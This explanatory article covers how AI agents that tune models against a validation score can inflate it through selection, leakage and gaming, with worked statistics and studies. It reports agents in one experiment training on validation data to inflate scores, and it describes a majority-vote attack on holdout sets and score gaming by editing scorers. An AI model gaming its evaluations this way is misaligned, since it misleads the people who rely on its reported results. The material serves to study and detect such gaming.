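# Keeping validation sets fixed and out of training when an AI agent tunes a model against its own score

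## The three data sets and the agent's loop

A validation set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use to compare versions of the model. Developers traditionally ran this cycle themselves, training a model, scoring it on the validation set, changing something and training again. AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results, can now repeat the cycle hundreds of times without a person. The agent uses the validation score to decide what to try next, and people then use the same score to judge the finished model. A long enough search can raise the score without making the model better at its task, so how far people can trust the score depends on how the validation set was handled.

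### What each set may influence

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets, which differ in what each is allowed to affect. The examples may look alike across sets, and they often come from a single random split.

- The training set determines the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs match the right answers. Where an agent tunes a prompt and leaves the weights alone, the training set is the examples from which it writes the prompt.
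- The validation set may affect choices between models, but not the weights of any of them. Developers score each candidate (one trained model, or one prompt) on this set, and use the scores to pick settings and to decide when to stop.
- The test set may affect nothing. Developers score the chosen candidate on it once, after the search has ended, and report the result.

"Held-out" describes any example that developers did not use for fitting, so it covers both validation and test sets. Many papers use "held-out set" or "evaluation set" without specifying whether the term refers to the validation set or the test set.

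A model's score on unseen examples estimates its performance on new ones, just as a poll estimates an election result. Suppose a spam filter would label a share *p* of all future messages correctly. We can't measure *p* directly, but if *n* held-out messages are drawn at random from the same source as the future ones, the filter has probability *p* of labeling each one correctly, and its average score over many such samples would equal *p*. The typical error of a single score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.9 and 400 messages, that is 1.5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many messages.

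The argument requires that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, and that the model not depend on which examples happened to land in the set. Training examples fail the second condition badly, since a large enough model can memorise their answers and learn nothing that carries over to a new message. A validation set satisfies it for the first candidate. After that, whoever runs the search uses each score to choose the next candidate, which is called adaptive reuse. Later candidates therefore depend slightly on the validation set, even though none of its examples entered training. A test set avoids this problem because nobody acts on its score.

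In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the economist Minchul Shin (2026) gave a coding agent three independent runs of about 200 experiments each to find a better way of combining professional forecasts of euro-area growth. Data from 1999 to 2016 guided the search and so served as a validation set. Shin kept the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 outside the agent's workspace and later used them as a test set. The table shows each run's forecast error relative to that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the run did better than the average.

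| Run | Validation (1999–2016) | Test (2017–2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs looked successful during the search, but run 3 did worse than a simple baseline in the test period. That period is short and includes the pandemic, and Shin treats the significance tests on it as descriptive only, so the exact sizes of the differences deserve little weight. Some evaluators now build the same separation between validation and test data into their rules. In AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, agents work to improve a validation score for 24 hours, while a hidden test set is used to measure how quickly they find solutions that generalise.

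### The loop in its simplest form

Shin adapted the loop from Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository. Andrej Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. The repository has three files that matter. One, prepare.py, holds the data preparation and the scorer, the code that turns a model's outputs into a score, and nobody edits it during a run. The agent may rewrite anything in train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure. A person writes the agent's instructions in program.md. The agent then works through a short cycle:

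1. It reads the code and the results so far, and forms a hypothesis, such as a different learning rate or one layer fewer.
2. It edits train.py.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It runs the scorer, which returns one number, the validation bits per byte.
5. If the number fell, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version, and in either case it starts again.

Bits per byte measures how well a language model predicts text. The better the predictions, the fewer bits it takes to encode each byte of the validation text. Because the unit is the byte, the agent can change the model's vocabulary without changing the scale of the score. The fixed time budget makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, and allows about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy notes that it also makes results from different hardware incomparable. The design has a validation set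 but no test set.

Formally, the loop is a search for the minimum score. In Shin's version, the agent reads a log of all earlier scripts before proposing each new one, and after *K* experiments it returns the script with the lowest score.

In Karpathy's best-known run, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training, according to a post he made on X that Kahn (2026) cites in *The Karpathy Loop*. VentureBeat gives both figures as approximate and reports that the model had 12 layers. Back-to-back five-minute runs would yield only 576 experiments in 48 hours, so the private version of autoresearch that Karpathy used presumably ran some experiments in parallel or made them shorter.

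The 20 changes also helped on a test outside the loop. Karpathy maintains a public record of how long eight GPUs need to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a composite of 22 evaluations. nanochat's *Leaderboard* credits the agent's changes with cutting that time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%, on a model with 24 layers. Because training is slightly random, Karpathy trained five identical copies, and their average CORE score was 0.2690. Seven copies of the previous record holder, which had trained for longer, had ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. This is decent evidence that the agent had found real improvements and not just quirks of one validation set.

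### Pioneer Agent

In autoresearch, a person supplies the data, the scorer and a working script. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that can instead start from a sentence, such as an instruction to fine-tune a certain small model on a certain task. The agent is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in an isolated container with web search, an unrestricted command line and tools to read and edit files. It can delegate work to sub-agents that share its file system, so that one writes training data while another builds the validation set. It trains much smaller models: Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B for generating text, and GLiNER2 for classifying text and extracting names from it.

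The agent first works out what kind of task it has and searches the web for data and published results. It downloads the real data if the task is a known benchmark, and uses examples written by a larger "teacher" model if the task is custom and has no public data. Before any training, the agent assembles a validation set of positive, negative and boundary cases. It keeps this set fixed and out of the training data. It then builds the training set, typically 100–200 examples for classification and 500–3,000 for text generation.

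Each round trains at least two configurations in parallel and scores both on the whole validation set. The agent then reads the items the models got wrong and decides what to change. Atreja and colleagues write a configuration as π = (*D*, *H*, *S*), where *D* is the data, *H* is the settings (such as the base model, learning rate and number of passes over the data) and *S* is the learning strategy, for instance whether the training examples show bare answers or worked reasoning. The agent looks for the π with the highest validation score *f*(π). There is no formula for *f*, so finding each value requires a full training run.

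What the agent does next depends on the score:

| Validation score | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Rework the training data: look for missing labels, mismatched inputs or too few hard negatives (inputs that resemble a case but need a different answer) |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Leave the data alone and tune the settings |
| Above 0.95 | Add two or three targeted training examples for each remaining pattern of failure |
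| Lower than in the previous round | Return to the previous data and settings at once |

The bands are based on the idea that a low score usually points to bad data, a middling one to poor settings, and a high one to a few specific gaps. Under the rollback rule, the agent undoes a change after a drop of any size. On a validation set of 400 items, a one-point drop is four answers, which can easily happen by chance, so the agent will sometimes undo a harmless change.

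In some runs the agent also keeps a graph of everything it has tried and uses a formula to choose which earlier attempt to build on. For each attempt, the formula adds the average validation score of its descendants to *c*(*t*)·√(ln *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number of visits to this one. The second term favours branches the agent has visited less often. The factor *c*(*t*) shrinks as the search goes on, so the agent's choice depends increasingly on past validation scores.

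The search stops when the score passes 0.96 or the agent has used 1,500 reasoning steps. The agent may lower the score threshold if it concludes that more training cannot fix the remaining errors. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama ended at 48.6% after nine rounds, and the agent attributed the remaining errors to the limited knowledge a model of that size can store.

Across eight tasks, the agent took 4 to 13 rounds at two configurations per round, so it tried at least 8 to 26 candidates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama rose from 5.3% to 72.6% and Qwen from 91.7% to 93.3%. These are validation scores, measured on the same data the agent used to guide its search. Picking the best of a couple of dozen candidates might explain a good part of Qwen's 1.6-point gain, but it cannot explain Llama's gain of 67 points.

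Pioneer Agent has a second mode for models already in use, in which it trains them on corrected versions of their failures. In this mode it also checks each update against a regression set, which contains inputs the old model handled correctly, and allows at most two new errors.

### What changes when an agent runs the search

The cycle is old. In *nanochat*, the project whose training code autoresearch simplifies, Karpathy (2025) describes changing something by hand, retraining a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and seeing whether it helped. Automating the cycle isn't new either. Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large labs have used for years. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because an agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. That seems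 right, but this freedom also lets an agent return anything that raises the score, while a conventional search over learning rates can only return a learning rate.

The agent differs from a human team most obviously in how many trials it runs. A person who checks a handful of ideas a day would need months to reach the agent's 700, and would probably drop most of them untested. On Karpathy's GPT-2 record, people took about five weeks in early 2026 to cut the time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours, and the agent cut it by a further 11% in two days. The largest single saving, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from a contributor's suggestion to use a different training data set, so the agent's ideas were not necessarily better.

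Fewer people watch the runs, too. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran a similar contest between agents, instructed them to "never stop, never ask for input". An engineer writing for O'Reilly left autoresearch running overnight and woke to find that the agent had run 40 experiments and kept nine. A code-formatting tool had been silently changing one of the settings before each run, which wasted about four hours of computing. The agent continued to propose ideas and log plausible numbers, and the engineer noticed the problem only because the scores had stopped improving.

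The two systems also differ in who controls the evaluation. In autoresearch, a person wrote the scorer, and the agent has instructions not to change it. Pioneer Agent selects the validation items, sometimes has another model write the answers, trains the candidates, reads their mistakes, decides whether the target score was realistic and reports the result. A small human team may also do all of this, but it makes far fewer attempts, and a colleague can object during the process.

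Three faults can then make a validation score too high, and people often confuse them. Overfitting to the score happens when the search settles on a candidate that suits the particular validation items, even though everyone followed the rules and no item entered training. Leakage is any route by which information about validation or test items reaches training, such as a copied question, a close paraphrase, or an agent that writes training examples after reading the items its model got wrong. Gaming means raising the score by exploiting the scorer, or the access to it, without improving at the task, as when an agent edits the scoring script.

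## Why choosing by a validation score inflates it

Since it breaks no rule, overfitting to the score is the easiest of these faults to miss. The case for expecting it rests on three premises:

1. A score on *n* validation items is a noisy estimate of a candidate's true performance.
2. The agent loop keeps the candidate with the highest score.
3. Earlier scores shape the later candidates.

The first two already imply that the winning score is too high on average. The third can make the excess much larger.

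A validation set is a finite sample, so each candidate's score is partly luck, and choosing the highest score favours candidates that were lucky. Pioneer Agent avoids one kind of error by training and scoring every candidate in full instead of predicting scores from shortened runs. Atreja and colleagues write that the scores in its search graph therefore "reflect true task performance", but full runs don't remove the luck that comes from a finite validation set.

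### The best of many noisy scores

A candidate's validation score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items happen to be in the set. If someone picks the candidate before seeing any scores, that error averages zero. But picking the highest scorer among many candidates favors those with positive errors, so the winner's error averages more than zero, and that average is the selection bias.

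If the pool of candidates is fixed in advance, the winner's validation score is, on average, at least as high as its true accuracy. The winner scores at least as high as the candidate with the best true accuracy, and that candidate's score equals its true accuracy on average. So the winning score is on average at least the best true accuracy in the pool, which the winner's own true accuracy cannot exceed.

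To see the size of the effect, suppose an agent submits candidates that each have a true accuracy of 90%, with independent errors. The standard error of one score is 2.1 percentage points on 200 validation items and 0.7 points on 2,000. The table gives the average score of the highest-scoring candidate.

| Candidates | Best score, 200 items | Best score, 2,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
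| 10 | 93.1% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| 500 | 95.8% | 92.0% |

In this example, the best score in the agent's log would climb quickly at first and then more slowly, much as it does when a model really improves, even though no candidate was better than the first. The excess grows slowly, though. It is at most about √(2 ln *K*) standard errors for *K* candidates, so going from 50 candidates to 500 adds only slightly more than a point on the smaller set.

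Selection is more harmful when a search continues until a candidate exceeds a set score, or gate, such as Pioneer Agent's 0.96. On a validation set of 100 items, a candidate with a true accuracy of 90% passes if it gets at least 97 right, which happens 0.8% of the time. Over 50 independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0078)^50, or about a third. For 8 to 26 tries, the range of minimum counts across Pioneer Agent's tasks, the chance would be 6% to 18%.

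With 400 items, a candidate with a true accuracy of 90% would pass only about twice in a million tries. But a candidate just below the gate, with a true accuracy of 95%, would pass about 15% of the time, and 20 independent tries would have a 96% chance of including at least one pass. If a search stops as soon as a score passes, that score is more likely than most to include good luck.

### When earlier scores shape later candidates

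So far the pool of candidates has been fixed, but in an agent loop each score also influences what the agent builds next. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how much even one step of such feedback can add to the inflation. They studied machine-learning competitions, where participants submit answers and the organisers publish a score computed on some of the hidden labels. Those labels serve as a validation set, and the organisers keep the rest as a test set for the final ranking.

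Take a yes/no task with *n* = 1,000 validation items, and an attacker who knows nothing about it and has not even read the questions. The attack goes as follows:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers and note their scores. Each will be close to 50%.
2. Keep the lists that scored above half. Discard the others, or, to waste nothing, flip every answer in them, which turns a score of 48% into 52%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

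Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists. To keep the arithmetic below simple, *k* is the number of lists that go into the vote. With flipping, *k* is also the number of random submissions.

The score of a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), which is 1.6 points here. A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so a list that scored above half has an average score of 0.5 + 0.4/√*n*, or 51.3%. Now consider a single validation item. Each kept list is right about it with probability 51.3%, so among 500 lists the correct answer gets 256.3 votes on average, 6.3 more than half. The number of correct votes varies by chance with a standard deviation of √*k*/2, or 11.2. The average lead is therefore 0.56 standard deviations, and in general it is

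(0.4*k*/√*n*) ÷ (√*k*/2) = 0.8√(*k*/*n*).

The majority is correct with probability Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For *k* = 500 this is 71%.

So the final list scores about 71% on the validation set. On new items it scores 50%, because nothing in the procedure depended on their answers. Merely picking the best of the 500 random lists would have given a score of about 55%. The other 16 points come from the last submission, the only one that used earlier scores. (An attacker who discards the low-scoring lists has about 250 left from 500 submissions and ends up at about 66%.)

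Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the published score. That score became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the final list's accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. They also proved that the attack works even when published scores are accurate only to within 1/√*n* for *n* labels, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000, so rounding scores to a few decimal places does not prevent it.

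No sensible agent would submit random answers to a real task, but the combining step resembles ordinary practice. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that a refined version of the attack produces something close to boosting, a standard way to merge many weak models into a strong one. Pioneer Agent can also combine its highest-scoring attempts into one new candidate. Because it merges training recipes rather than individual answers, it has far less room to fit particular validation items, but it still chooses those recipes by their validation scores.

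### How many scores a validation set can support

If *k* candidates are fixed in advance and scored on *n* validation items, a standard bound says that the probability of any score missing the candidate's true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2*k*·exp(−2*ε*²*n*). Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of *ε* = √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)). With 1,000 validation items, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate, 7.0 for 500 and 9.4 for a million. The margin grows only like √(log *k*/*n*), so a validation set can support a very large number of fixed candidates.

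The proof adds up the probabilities of a bad estimate over all the candidates, so it fails for an agent loop, where the second candidate depends on the first score. A different sample of validation items could have led the agent to a different second candidate, and then to a different third, so the sum has to include every candidate that any sequence of scores could have produced. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) counts these sequences by the length of their description. If the feedback so far fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* sequences. Replacing *k* with 2^*k* inside the logarithm gives an error of about √(*k*/*n*), even when each round reveals only one bit.

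Feldman and colleagues show that the worst-case error for adaptive candidates on a yes/no task grows as √(*k*/*n*), and the majority-vote attack reaches this rate up to a constant factor. With 10,000 validation items, the standard guarantee keeps about 10^20 fixed candidates within five points of their true accuracy. In the adaptive case, about 250 random lists and one majority vote are enough to create a five-point error. Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, summarise the difference as exponentially many tests in the fixed case and linearly many in the naive adaptive one.

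The same counting argument gives better guarantees if the agent learns less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, consider a research agent that learns only whether each new model beat the best one so far. With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories could lead to the seventh improvement. The guaranteed margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout and Blum and Hardt's Ladder also restrict what each score reveals.

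These bounds describe the worst case, and most tasks are harder to attack than a yes/no task with random labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark of 50,000 images in 1,000 categories, which works like a validation set because researchers have reused it so often. They started from a model with about 75% accuracy and focused on choosing between its top guesses for each image. Their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. For a yes/no task with the same ratio of submissions to items, the formula above gives 10 points. Feldman and colleagues add that a well-meaning practitioner is less likely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

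An agent may have one advantage over the attacker, though. The bounds assume that the attacker sees only a score, while an agent that reads the validation items its candidate got wrong learns far more in each round. On a yes/no task, a complete list of the wrong answers reveals every label, since all the other answers were right. The agent could then construct a candidate that scores 100% after a single round, and the √(*k*/*n*) bound would not apply.

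### What happens in ordinary tuning

Cawley and Talbot (2010) thoroughly demonstrated the problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, long before agents ran the search. They studied model selection, the choice of settings such as how smooth a model's decision boundary should be. They built an artificial task with two input features so that they could calculate the true error of any model, then generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on every one.

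Tuning used four-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into four parts, trains on three, scores on the fourth, and averages the results over the four choices of held-out part. The average validation error fell throughout the 100 tuning steps, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. After that point, further changes to the settings lowered the validation error by fitting quirks of the 64 examples.

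In the artificial task, the size of the validation set strongly affected how well the chosen settings worked. Cawley and Talbot kept one training set fixed and chose settings using each of 100 validation sets of 64 items, then each of 100 sets of 256. The small sets usually led to good settings, but sometimes to a model that badly overfitted or underfitted its training data. With the larger sets, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones, and fewer models fitted badly.

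They also found the effect on 13 standard benchmarks, where they compared two versions of the same classifier. The simple version had one scale setting for all input features, while the flexible one had a separate setting for each. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one, even though it can match the simple version's best possible result by using the same setting for every feature. On a heart-disease data set, the flexible version had the better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. Having more settings to tune gave the search more ways to fit noise.

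Some researchers tuned their settings once on all the data and only then split it to estimate the error. Cawley and Talbot found that this gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks than repeating the tuning within each split. With just two settings to tune, the difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.2 points. It was largest on the breast-cancer data, where three classifiers they evaluated properly were only about 0.2 points apart, so tuning before splitting affected the reported error more than the choice of classifier did.

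These results mix two kinds of harm. The winner's score may be too high, and the search may have replaced a better candidate with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) separate the two in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They measure the first by the gap between the chosen candidate's validation and test scores. They call the second overtuning and define it as the true error of the current winner minus the lowest true error of any winner so far. A gap is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient, because a search can overstate every score and still rank the candidates correctly.

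To compare runs, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any winner made over the first candidate. Suppose the true error is 20% for the first candidate, 10% for a later winner, and 12% for the final winner. Relative overtuning is then 2/10, or 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of its gain. A value above 1, which they call severe, means that the final winner is worse than the first candidate.

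They calculated this figure from the published logs of seven large tuning studies, with test scores standing in for true performance. They left out runs in which the test score hardly improved at all, about 38.5% of the total, because the division becomes unstable there. Among the rest they found:

- no overtuning in about 60% of runs;
- relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70%;
- severe overtuning in about 10%.

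One of the studies showed almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%. All of these runs used random search or a fixed grid of settings, so earlier scores did not influence later candidates. Selection can therefore cause severe overtuning in one run in ten without adaptive reuse, though much of this presumably comes from small data sets and from runs where there was little to gain.

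Schneider and colleagues then looked more closely at 14,400 runs from one of the studies, each with 500 candidates on a yes/no task. The odds of overtuning rose as the search went on and then levelled off. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds were roughly half as high. They also used a statistical model to estimate the gap between validation and test accuracy. With 500 examples, 100 of them for validation, the gap was about 3 points for the simplest learning method and 5 for CatBoost, a more flexible one. Ten times as much data reduced both gaps by about 2.6 points. These figures may understate the bias a little, because the researchers retrained each model on all 500 or 5,000 examples before testing it.

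Letting the scores guide the search did surprisingly little harm. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two forms of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier scores to predict which settings are worth trying next. Across 250 candidates, Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely to overtune, but when it did, the loss was about a quarter smaller. One of the two forms also found candidates with significantly better test scores. Schneider and colleagues report that a 2025 comparison by Schröder and others found a larger validation–test gap for Bayesian optimisation, and slightly better test performance. Feedback can therefore inflate the validation score and still lead to a better model, because scores contain real information as well as noise.

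*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports similar results. It compares several methods for choosing learning algorithms and their settings over 200 rounds. Validation results were consistently somewhat better than test results, but the two improved together, and no method overfitted enough to need stopping early. Bertran and colleagues likewise found little overfitting in ordinary searches by AI agents. The worst-case theory correctly describes what can happen, but it predicts typical results poorly.

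### Similar candidates, large gains and large validation sets

This is partly because real candidates resemble one another. The table of best scores applies to candidates with independent errors, but an agent that changes one setting at a time produces models that mostly fail on the same items. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.8, the selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45. For 50 candidates on 200 items, it falls from about 4.5 points to 2.

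Blum and Hardt saw this kind of similarity in a competition on predicting photo quality, which had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The 50 leading submissions had highly correlated scores and failed on roughly the same photos. There was little overfitting, and the published scores were slightly worse than the final ones, apparently because the 3,600 photos used to compute them included more hard cases. Even so, when Blum and Hardt compared the top submission with each of the next nine and corrected for the number of comparisons, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it. When candidates are similar, the difference between their scores has less random error, but the real difference to detect is also smaller.

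The inflation also depends on how much the candidates' true accuracies differ. Suppose 50 candidates have an average true accuracy of 80%, and the agent scores them on 400 items, with a standard error of 2 points. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will score about 90% and have a true accuracy of about 88%. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the winner will score about 85% and have a true accuracy of about 81%. In general, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and *σ* is the standard error of a score. This share is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

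A search often moves from the first situation to the second as it runs out of large improvements. On ARC-Challenge, most of Llama's gain came early, when the model learned the answer format and reached 61.3%. Training on worked reasoning raised the score to 68.6%, and fusing two branches raised it to 72.6% in the sixth iteration. That last 4-point gain may be partly luck. The next five iterations all scored lower, which Atreja and colleagues take as confirmation that the search had converged. They may be right, but a lucky sixth score would have produced the same pattern, and only scoring the model on fresh items could distinguish the two explanations.

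Even when an inflated score picks the right candidate, its absolute value matters a lot for Pioneer Agent's fixed thresholds, and for anyone who reads the final score as an estimate of how well the model works. Schneider and colleagues note that tuning uses validation errors mainly to rank candidates, so their absolute values do not matter, which is reasonable for a search that only ranks.

The most direct remedy is a larger validation set. With 20,000 items, the best of 50 independent candidates with a true accuracy of 90% would score only about 90.5%. But the agent has to run every candidate on every item, and someone has to supply the correct answers. Protecting against the worst adaptive case takes even more items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder's guarantee requires a million validation items to limit the error to one point, which most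 competitions could not provide. It adds that if they could, the items might be better used in the training set, where they would allow more complex models. The guarantee may be pessimistic, since the paper reports no known efficient attack that does as much damage as the bound allows.

The trade-off between using examples for training and using them for validation is most severe on small custom tasks. Pioneer Agent would need 2,000 validation items to reduce the best-of-50 excess from 4.5 points to 1.5, as in the table. That is at least ten times as many examples as it typically uses to train a classifier.

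## How much agents overfit their validation sets in practice

The majority-vote attack overstated accuracy by 21 points after 500 random submissions. Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years with little sign of such overfitting. The first experiments on AI agents also show little sign of it, as long as the agents can't read the validation items. Results from machine-learning competitions are less reassuring.

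### The record before agents

In practice, researchers have long used the official test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs in ten categories, as validation sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new images, according to Bertran and colleagues' review of this work.

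Overfitting doesn't explain most of the drop, because improvements on the old images mostly carried over to the new ones. If the field had been fitting quirks of the old images, those improvements should have largely vanished, since later models would have benefited more from reuse of the old images. Most of the drop presumably occurred because the new images were a little harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared the public rankings, based on validation scores, with the final rankings, based on test scores, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

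Researchers have proposed several reasons why the worst case didn't happen. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out that real candidate models are similar, and prove tighter error bounds for models whose predictions mostly agree. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) model the behavior of analysts with ordinary habits, such as giving recent results more weight. These analysts overfit less than an attacker who exploits every score.

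Arora and Zhang (2021) offer a different explanation in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. They apply the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues to the length of a message that describes the winning model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the benchmark's reuse. For 50,000 items and a 100-bit message, the 95% margin of error is 2.7 percentage points. If the model could depend on everything in a log of 1,000 scores at 10 bits each, the margin would be 26 points. On this view, a long search causes little overfitting if the winning model can be described briefly to such a referee.

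### Rebuilding an agent's strategy from 32 tokens

Nobody can make a human researcher forget a benchmark, but a fresh copy of an agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used this to test the short-description idea directly. Claude Opus played all the roles:

1. An *explorer* edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation items are not in its workspace, and a separate program does the scoring.
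2. Whenever the explorer sets a new best score, a *compressor* reads its logs and code and writes down the strategy in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32.
3. A fresh *reproducer* gets the note and the training data, and builds the model. It sees no validation scores and none of the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid it to tune settings.
4. The researchers score the rebuilt model on the validation set and on a test set that none of the agents has seen.

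The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images, generating images, modelling text and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except in the text-modelling task, which used 5 million tokens.

The explorers' validation and test scores stayed close on all eight tasks. There were 41 checkpoints, each marking a new best score by an explorer. At 38 of them, the model rebuilt from a 32-token note came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. Longer notes also succeeded at 38. The short notes failed at two checkpoints on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, where they left out details that mattered.

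Bertran and colleagues left the note blank on six tasks to check whether Claude's existing ability to train good models could explain the reproducers' success. The reproducers then did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never approached its later ones, so they needed the notes to reproduce the improvements.

In the text-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, yet reproducers matched its result using notes as short as 16 tokens. With 8-token notes, performance collapsed because the compressor had to leave out the batch size and two details of the architecture.

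The 5% criterion could miss an inflation of three or four points, because a rebuilt model passes with 89.5% when the explorer scores 94%. The formal guarantee doesn't help much either, since its margin is about 20 points for a 32-token note, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it gives every string of tokens equal weight, whereas real notes draw on a small set of familiar choices.

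Comparing validation and test scores directly gives better evidence. In a variant where the explorer learned only whether each model was a new best, the gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points. But the validation sets were large enough to prevent much inflation from selection alone. At 94% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 items is 0.34 points, and the best of 300 equally good, independent candidates would score only about one point too high. With 200 items, the excess would be about five times as large. The experiment shows that a few hundred rounds of feedback did not add much to the inflation expected from selection alone, but it doesn't show that the gaps would have been as small with a small validation set.

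Claude may also have seen validation items in its own training, since most of the data sets are public. Bertran and colleagues think this had little effect, because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they say that only data collected after Claude's training would settle the question.

### When agents could read the validation items

The same agents overfitted badly in a second experiment, which Bertran and colleagues designed to provoke overfitting. The agents could now open the validation set and read individual items and labels. Their instructions made validation performance the only objective, to be pursued no matter what. The researchers also shrank the validation set for five of the eight tasks, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200. For two of those five, they added wrong labels, which a model can match only by memorising them.

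At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the test score. On every task, the agents used essentially the same trick of training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned the finished model on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some trained only on it in a second phase.

Training on validation data is leakage rather than overfitting to the score, so the 38 checkpoints are weak evidence of how much an ordinary search inflates its results. They do show how readily an agent will use validation data when it can reach the files and has a strong incentive. The experiment changed the access and the instructions together, so their effects can't be separated. The agents also trained on validation data in the three tasks where the set kept its full size, so a smaller set wasn't necessary for the leakage to occur.

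The researchers then had fresh agents rebuild these models too, from notes of up to 128 tokens. They raised an alarm whenever the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than that of the rebuilt model:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation score more than 10% better than test score | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller gap | 6 | 58 |

The check caught every large gap and raised six false alarms among the 64 other checkpoints. It works because a short note can't hold thousands of labels, and the reproducer has no validation data to train on. The reproducer is also instructed to ignore any step that uses validation data. The check was therefore almost certain to catch this fault, and its perfect detection rate comes from searches on only eight tasks.

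The check is still attractive because it compares two validation scores and so needs no test set. A developer with few labelled examples could run it with some extra model training. But it can't detect small amounts of inflation. A checkpoint with a gap of 8% counts as honest in the table, and a search that gains two points by luck would normally pass.

### Competitions where the agent makes its own validation set

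MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets the task description and the training data, and it earns a medal if its predictions on a hidden test set would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. Human participants had a public leaderboard, with a fixed validation set that the organisers controlled. The agents in the studies below have neither, so they have to hold out part of the training data themselves, and they may split it differently each time.

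Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents lose by choosing their submissions by validation score. If each run had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead, the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

The selection gap is the difference in test score between the model with the best test score and the model with the best validation score. It is an upper limit on what better validation could gain, and no real selection rule could recover all of it, because choosing by test score turns the test set into a validation set and the highest of many test scores is partly luck. The selection gap can be zero even when validation and test scores differ widely, as long as validation ranks the models correctly.

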